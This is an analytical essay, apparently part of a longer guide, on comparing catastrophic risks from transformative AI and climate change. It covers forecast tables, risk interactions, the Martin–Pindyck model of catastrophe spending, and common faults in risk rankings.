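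The same method applies to AI. Suppose climate change multiplies the chance of war by 1.5, AI multiplies it by 2, and the effects multiply together. A 1% chance then becomes 3%. Adding the separate increases, half a point from climate change and one point from AI, would give only 2.5%. The remaining half point arises only when both are present. Preventing climate change would then lower the chance of war from 3% to 2%, twice the reduction it would bring without AI. Greater danger from AI can therefore be a reason to do more about climate change.

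Outcome categories can also overlap. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that permanent disempowerment may include extinction. If there is a 3% chance that people permanently lose control to AI, and this includes a 1% chance that they die out, the total chance of either outcome is 3%, not 4%.

### Whether ranking still makes sense

Early researchers of global catastrophes mostly assessed hazards one at a time, as Ord did in his table. *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues), which analyses a database of 3,437 documents, reports that other researchers criticize this approach as too simple. Some critics distinguish the hazard from people's exposure to it, their vulnerability and their response. Others study a global "polycrisis", in which crises in several systems feed one another.

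These criticisms are a strong objection to ranking hazards by direct cause and treating the result as a complete guide to spending. If climate change raises the risk of war and war raises the risk from AI, no single number can represent what climate change contributes. Each hazard's rank also depends on how the analyst divides the shared risk.

People still have to choose between actions. A government with a fixed budget, for example, might have to decide whether to fund laboratory inspections or forest protection. To compare how much each would reduce the total risk, it needs estimates of each risk separately and of how strongly the risks affect each other.

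Interactions also have to be strong enough to matter. Suppose one danger has a 3% direct chance of causing a catastrophe, and another has a 0.1% direct chance but also makes war more likely. If the chance of war would otherwise be 1%, the second danger would have to raise it above 3.9% to contribute more in total. An analyst who doubts that it could nearly quadruple the chance of war can keep the original order without knowing exactly how strong the connection is. If a plausible increase would reverse the order, the analyst should report that the ranking is uncertain.

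Different routes can also require different responses, even when they start from the same technology. For decisive AI risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced development, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. A government could not tell from a single estimate for "AI" how to divide its money between the two.

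Studying how risks interact can reveal useful actions that would not be apparent from a list of hazards. The International Science Council recommends looking for "circuit-breaker" measures, which stop one failure from causing the next. In the example of climate change and war, an agreement that kept droughts from worsening border disputes could reduce risk by up to half a percentage point, even if it reduced neither warming nor the number of nuclear weapons.

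## A worked comparison of AI and ecological breakdown

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether transformative AI is a larger danger than climate change and the related ecological breakdown. The answer may depend on the kind of harm, so the analyst compares them on three outcomes: an existential catastrophe by 2100, the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100, and serious harm to at least 200 million people by 2050. Serious harm means death, lasting illness, severe hunger, or the loss of a home or livelihood.

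The analyst then looks for a low, a middle and a high published probability for each danger. A dash in a cell means that there is no defensible figure, not that the risk is zero.

| Outcome | Danger | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | AI | 0.12%, sceptics | 3%, tournament specialists | 20%, worried group |
| | Climate and ecosystems | – | 0.1%, Ord | – |
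| A tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | AI | 2%, experts, if progress is slow | 4%, Metaculus | 12%, tournament specialists |
| | Climate and ecosystems | – | – | – |
| Serious harm to 200 million people by 2050 | AI | At least 0.7%, superforecasters | – | At least 5%, experts, if progress is rapid |
| | Climate and ecosystems | – | – | – |

Eight of the nine cells for AI have a figure, compared with only one of the nine for climate change. This is partly because the organizers of the 2022 tournament left climate change out of their questions about mass death, on experts' advice that its effects would be too slow to meet the five-year limit.

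*Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that none of the combined forecasts of existential risk looks reliable, partly because nobody has good evidence that people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones. Analysts should therefore put little trust in any single cell, but they can still use the figures to see which changes would reverse the ranking.

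### Existential catastrophe by 2100

The low and high figures for AI, 0.12% from the sceptics and 20% from the worried group, come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which reports on a project of 22 people with opposed views. The middle figure, 3%, is the median among AI specialists in the 2022 tournament, and it covers extinction only.

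The middle cell could also hold the 5% median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The survey's question fits the outcome better because it included permanent disempowerment, but it had no end date. The mean answer was higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high figures.

The table leaves out the most extreme individual estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists an estimate of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts the risk at 10% to 20% but says anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

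Ord put AI at 10% and climate change at 0.1%, a ratio of 100 to 1. Replacing Ord's AI figure with the superforecasters' median for extinction, 0.38%, lowers the ratio to about 4 to 1. However, Ord's figures run to 2120 and include permanent collapse, while the superforecasters' figure covers only extinction by 2100. Their AI figure would be higher if it included futures in which people survive but live permanently under the control of machines. The difference in dates matters less, because at a constant hazard rate Ord's climate figure would be about 0.08% by 2100, which makes the ratio nearly 5 to 1.

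A more serious problem is that the 4 to 1 ratio takes its AI figure from the superforecasters and its climate figure from Ord. The superforecasters didn't estimate the risk from climate change, but their estimates for other dangers were lower than Ord's. Their figure was about three quarters of his for nuclear weapons, one twenty-sixth for AI, and about one 330th for engineered pathogens, partly because they were estimating a narrower outcome. If their climate figure were also three quarters of Ord's, the ratio would be about 5 to 1. If it were one twenty-sixth of his, the ratio would return to 100 to 1. The superforecasters would therefore probably put the ratio higher than 4 to 1.

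Climate change is also a risk factor for other catastrophes, which could narrow the gap. Nobody has published a good estimate of this indirect risk. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from nuclear weapons and from natural and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.09%. Even if climate change accounted for all of that risk, its total would rise only from 0.1% to 0.19%, half the figure for AI. To match AI, it would have to contribute another 0.2 percentage points through causes that the tournament did not list.

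On Ord's figures, the indirect share would have to be larger still. The risks other than AI in his total add up to 6.7 percentage points, so climate change would remain behind AI even if it contributed to all of them. Climate change might also make an AI catastrophe more likely. But a catastrophe that needed both would count towards both totals, so it could narrow the gap but not put climate change ahead.

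One published figure reverses the ranking and puts AI slightly below climate change. Hadshar reports separate results for the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers. These 16 people gave AI a 0.088% chance of causing extinction by 2100, while Ord gives climate change 0.1%. But this compares one of the groups least worried about AI with an author who gives higher figures for nearly every risk, and the same 16 people might well have given climate change a lower figure than Ord did.

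A more convincing reversal would depend on how much damage warming does. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extreme warming this century. Such warming would need a 60% chance of permanently ruining humanity's prospects to match the 3% middle figure for AI, or about an 8% chance to match the superforecasters' 0.38%. Few people who study the subject would defend 60%, but someone who thinks survivors of a collapse might never rebuild could defend 8%. AI poses the greater risk of permanent ruin under most combinations of figures, and the difference depends mainly on how hard AI will be to control and whether people could recover from an ecological collapse.

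### A tenth of humanity by 2100

The newest figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 if progress is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Slow progress means that by 2030 AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers, while rapid progress means that by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

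Optimists and pessimists in the survey agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before one on this scale occurred.

The middle figure of 4% comes from the public forecasting site Metaculus, as Hadshar lists it, and the 12% comes from the 2022 tournament.

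No comparable figure exists for climate change, but the 2026 survey suggests a rough ceiling of about 5%. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees a 15% chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI, which leaves about 5 percentage points for all other causes. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the risk from AI at 2% and attributes roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. The total is then about 6.7%, which again leaves about 5 points for other causes. These figures are approximate because medians do not combine exactly.

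Those 5 points would have to cover nuclear war, natural pandemics and climate change together. Climate change would need more than 2 of them to exceed the risk from AI in the slow world, and even all 5 would not be enough in the rapid world.

This ceiling applies only to deaths within five years. Over the whole period from 2027 to 2100, climate change would have to cause an average of about 10.8 million extra deaths a year to reach 800 million. A forecaster quoted by Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, says the World Health Organization expects 250,000 additional deaths a year by 2050. The required average is 43 times that figure, and only something like a long famine across several regions, or a war that followed from it, could plausibly cause so many deaths.

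The chance of such a famine is uncertain enough that either AI or ecological breakdown could pose the greater risk. The earlier assumptions were a 45% chance that major ecosystems start to collapse and a 20% chance that this leads to several years of failed harvests worldwide, which together give a 9% chance of those failures. If one such crisis in four killed 800 million people, the risk would be 2.25%, slightly more than AI's 2% in the slow world. If one in twenty did, it would be 0.45%. AI therefore probably poses the greater risk of this outcome, but that is much less certain than for existential catastrophe, especially if AI progress is slow.

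The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Samotsvety, whose forecasters estimated both risks, though at a far lower threshold. They put the chance of AI directly killing more than a million people in any one of the next ten years at 10%, and the chance of climate change doing so at 2.5%, again a ratio of 4 to 1.

Seven forecasters took part, but the results include only six estimates for AI and three for climate change. The AI estimates ranged from 1% to 40% and the climate estimates from 1% to 5%, so some of the forecasters may well have ranked climate change first. The group also counted an event under every danger that contributed to it. A world war fought with an AI-designed biological weapon would count under war, biological weapons and AI. At least one forecaster's AI estimate included wars fought with AI, which others might class simply as wars.

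### Serious harm by 2050

The figures for AI are minimums for this outcome, because any event that killed 800 million people would also do serious harm to at least 200 million. Superforecasters gave AI a 0.73% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, and the median expert in the 2026 survey gave it 5% if progress is rapid. The chance of serious harm could be much higher than either figure.

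Other published figures for AI do not fit this outcome. In the 2026 survey, the median expert saw a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050, but an event could qualify by killing just 50 people or causing $100 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, with rapid progress, experts saw a roughly 25% chance that two of eight large democracies would become authoritarian by 2040. That could affect anywhere from about 100 million people to well over a billion, depending on the countries. An analyst who counts the loss of self-government as serious harm might use this figure, but the survey did not establish how much of that 25% chance was due to AI.

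There is no published probability that climate change will cause this outcome, but some of the harm is already happening. Coral reefs benefit up to a billion people. If the loss of the reefs deprived one in five of them of a livelihood or an essential source of food, that alone would harm up to 200 million people. Failed harvests, floods and heat would add to the total. Deaths would be a small part of it, at 6 million if 250,000 people died each year from 2027 to 2050.

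Climate change therefore probably ranks above AI on this outcome. It could do this much harm through processes already observed, while AI could do so only if its capabilities or uses changed greatly. The ranking could reverse if AI left 200 million people without a livelihood before governments found another way to support them.

Comparing average deaths can also produce a different ranking from comparing probabilities. If climate change killed 250,000 extra people a year for ten years, the toll would be 2.5 million. Samotsvety's forecasters gave AI a 10% chance of killing more than a million people in a single year of that decade. That event would have to kill 25 million people for AI's average toll to match that of climate change. AI could therefore be four times as likely as climate change to cause a sudden disaster and still kill fewer people on average over the decade.

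### Why the larger risk may not come first

A government could accept all three rankings and still not know where to spend its money. The usual approach is to prevent every catastrophe for which the benefit of prevention exceeds the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015) showed in *Averting Catastrophes* that this can fail when the catastrophes are large, because paying to prevent one leaves society poorer and makes paying to prevent the next more painful.

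Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at some future date unless people prevent them. Each would halve consumption, so both together would cut it to a quarter. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at the later date. If C₀ is consumption today and C₁ is consumption later, welfare is:

V = −(1/C₀ + 1/C₁)

The values are negative, and those closer to zero are better. The formula gives a loss more weight when people have less to begin with.

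| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society does best to prevent only one of the two catastrophes, even though each is worth preventing when considered separately. Society would give up to 40% of its consumption to prevent either one alone, and the cost is only 35%. But after paying to prevent the first, it would give up only a third of its remaining consumption to prevent the second, which is less than the cost.

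The threat of a second catastrophe also makes the first more worth preventing, because people who expect to be poor later have more reason to protect what they will have. If only one catastrophe threatened, society would give up at most 33% of consumption to prevent it, instead of 40%.

Martin and Pindyck then built a fuller model in which catastrophes strike at random. Let w be the largest share of consumption that society would give up to prevent a catastrophe, τ the share that prevention actually costs, and η the aversion to risk. They convert the shares into measures of benefit and cost:

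B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

If society is already going to prevent the first catastrophe, the second is worth preventing only if:

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

Suppose that η is 3, that society would give up 60% of consumption to prevent the first catastrophe and 20% to prevent the second, and that preventing the second costs 10%. Then B₁ is 5.25 and B₂/K₂ is about 2.4. This is below the hurdle of 6.25, so society should not prevent the second catastrophe, although doing so is worth twice its cost when considered separately. Martin and Pindyck also give an example with three catastrophes in which the best policy is to prevent the two smaller ones and accept the largest. A government that started with the largest catastrophe and worked down would miss this policy.

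"Averting Catastrophes", by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, applies its model to rough figures for seven catastrophes, including climate change, a deadly virus and nuclear terrorism. For climate change, it assumes a 0.4% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cut consumption by 20% on average, and that preventing it would permanently cost 4% of consumption. With η, the measure of risk aversion, at 2, the best policy is to prevent five of the seven and leave out climate change and earthquakes. With η at 4, the best policy includes climate change but leaves out bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. People who agree on every probability and cost can therefore disagree about climate policy because some are more averse to risk than others.

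Martin and Pindyck describe their figures as speculative, and they kept the climate hazard constant although they expected it to rise. Their seven catastrophes did not include AI. If it were added, an AI danger that nobody prevented would make climate protection more valuable, but an expensive programme to prevent it would make climate spending harder to justify. The model also assumes that society survives each catastrophe, so it fits the second and third outcomes better than extinction.

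The effect nearly disappears when the costs are small compared with the economy and there are not too many projects. Replacing a country's energy system costs enough for the hurdle to matter, but another research grant on AI safety does not. Many small projects can still add up. If preventing each catastrophe on a long list were worth 2% of consumption and cost 1.5%, then with η at 2, society should prevent only about 17 of them.

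### Where the next unit of effort does most good

When the extra sum is modest, the analyst can return to the simpler measure of how much risk the money removes. Suppose one danger has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an extra $1 billion would remove a thousandth of that risk. A second danger has a 0.5% chance, and the same money would remove a hundredth of it. The money would reduce the first risk by 0.003 percentage points and the second by 0.005, so it would do more good against the smaller danger.

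**Tractability** is how far effort can reduce a danger. People know how to cut emissions and measure the results, but they know much less about how to keep a highly capable AI system under control. Hadshar points out that if nothing could reduce the risk from AI, the size of that risk would be irrelevant to spending decisions.

Experts seem to think the risk from AI can be reduced. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of harm from AI over five years. If organizations and governments added no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With practical safeguards in place, only five stayed above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Counting how many risks exceed 10% can exaggerate the improvement, because a fall from 10.5% to 9.5% counts as much as a fall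 from 20% to 6%. The experts were also predicting the effect of safeguards that nobody had yet tested on that scale.

**Existing spending** matters because the first money usually goes to the best opportunities. Suppose each doubling of annual spending removes 5% of a danger, and people spend $1 billion a year on one danger and $1 trillion on another. An extra $1 billion doubles the first budget but adds only 0.1% to the second. The second danger would have to be about 700 times as large for the extra money to do as much good there. Governments and companies spend far more on clean energy than on AI safety, though much of the clean-energy money is invested for profit and would be spent anyway. Some climate spending may also avoid diminishing returns, since solar panels and batteries have become cheaper as people bought more of them.

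When the tournament's organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and specialists gave AI the largest share. When they asked how to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear risk first and AI second. The difference suggests that participants saw AI as relatively neglected, which is also how Hadshar reads it. The result is weaker evidence about climate change, for which participants had made no forecast of mass deaths.

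**The time left to act** probably favours early work on AI, because the chance to make AI safe might end suddenly, whereas the chance to limit warming shrinks each year. Nobody knows how much time there is, and AI safeguards that are ready a year too late might be useless. A wind farm that opens a year late still prevents emissions for the rest of its life, although the carbon dioxide released during the delay stays in the air for a very long time.

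Shared measures help against both dangers. For example, power grids can be built to withstand both storms and cyberattacks. When one policy would prevent two catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck treat them as a single catastrophe. In their two-catastrophe example, preventing both with a shared measure would be better than preventing one at a cost of 35% of consumption, as long as the shared measure cost less than about 57%. Real measures rarely prevent either danger completely, and a shared measure that reduces each only slightly may be worse than a good measure against a single danger.

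The analyst also has to count the downsides of each measure. Slowing AI could delay benefits as well as harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters expect large gains in health and income but little change in life satisfaction. Cutting emissions costs money but also reduces air pollution.

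These considerations favour spending a small extra sum aimed at existential risk on AI safety, provided that capable people can use the money. They do not support cutting climate programmes to pay for it. The amount that AI safety could absorb soon is small compared with climate spending, and climate change is probably more likely than AI to do serious harm to hundreds of millions of people by 2050.

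### Judging someone else's comparison

Comparing forecasts with different thresholds and periods can produce a convincing but meaningless ranking. Samotsvety gave a 2.5% chance that climate change will cause a million deaths in a single year within the next ten. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Climate change has the higher figure here, but by Samotsvety's threshold, AI is four times as likely as climate change to cause a catastrophe.

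Thresholds for catastrophe can differ in severity even within one study. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilization, such as a permanent authoritarian order. They acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that such an order might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. They also assumed no new safeguards for their highest estimate, 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, so it is not directly comparable to a climate forecast that includes planned emissions cuts.

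The attention a risk receives is easily mistaken for evidence of its severity. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the organizers polled their audience, whose average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already, and the question was worded slightly differently. Concern also varies between groups. In the World Economic Forum's *Global risks 2034*, academics and civil society groups put a lack of economic opportunity among the ten most severe long-term risks, but public officials did not.

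Agreement can mislead in the same way. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the researchers' survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of their estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is closer to one opinion repeated many times than to 241 independent judgements.

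| Fault | How it shows | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Annual figures mixed with century figures | One figure is a rate per year and the other a total to 2100, or one has no period at all | Convert both to the same period and state any assumption of a constant hazard rate |
| Unequal thresholds | One danger counts at a million deaths and the other only at 800 million | Use one threshold, or treat the figure for the stricter outcome as a minimum |
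| A time limit that excludes slow harm | Deaths count only if they fall within a few years of each other | Count all deaths above the baseline over the whole period |
| Mitigation assumed for one risk only | One forecast assumes no new safeguards and the other assumes that governments keep their promises | Compare both dangers with new safeguards, then both without |
| Public attention taken as evidence | Headlines, polls or rankings of concern take the place of a probability | Look for a record, a mechanism or forecasts with stated reasons |
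| Repeated opinions counted separately | Many sources give the same round number | Trace the number to its origin and count it once |
| Different judges for each danger | The AI figure comes from a worried group and the climate figure from a calm one | Use the same people for both, or test how far the ranking depends on the choice |
| An empty cell treated as zero | A danger adds nothing to the total because nobody has estimated it | Leave the cell empty and work out what value would reverse the ranking |
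| Direct causes only | A danger that mainly makes others worse comes near the bottom | Estimate the indirect share and show it separately |
| The larger risk taken as the better use of money | A budget follows directly from a ranking of dangers | Compare how much risk each extra unit of spending would remove |
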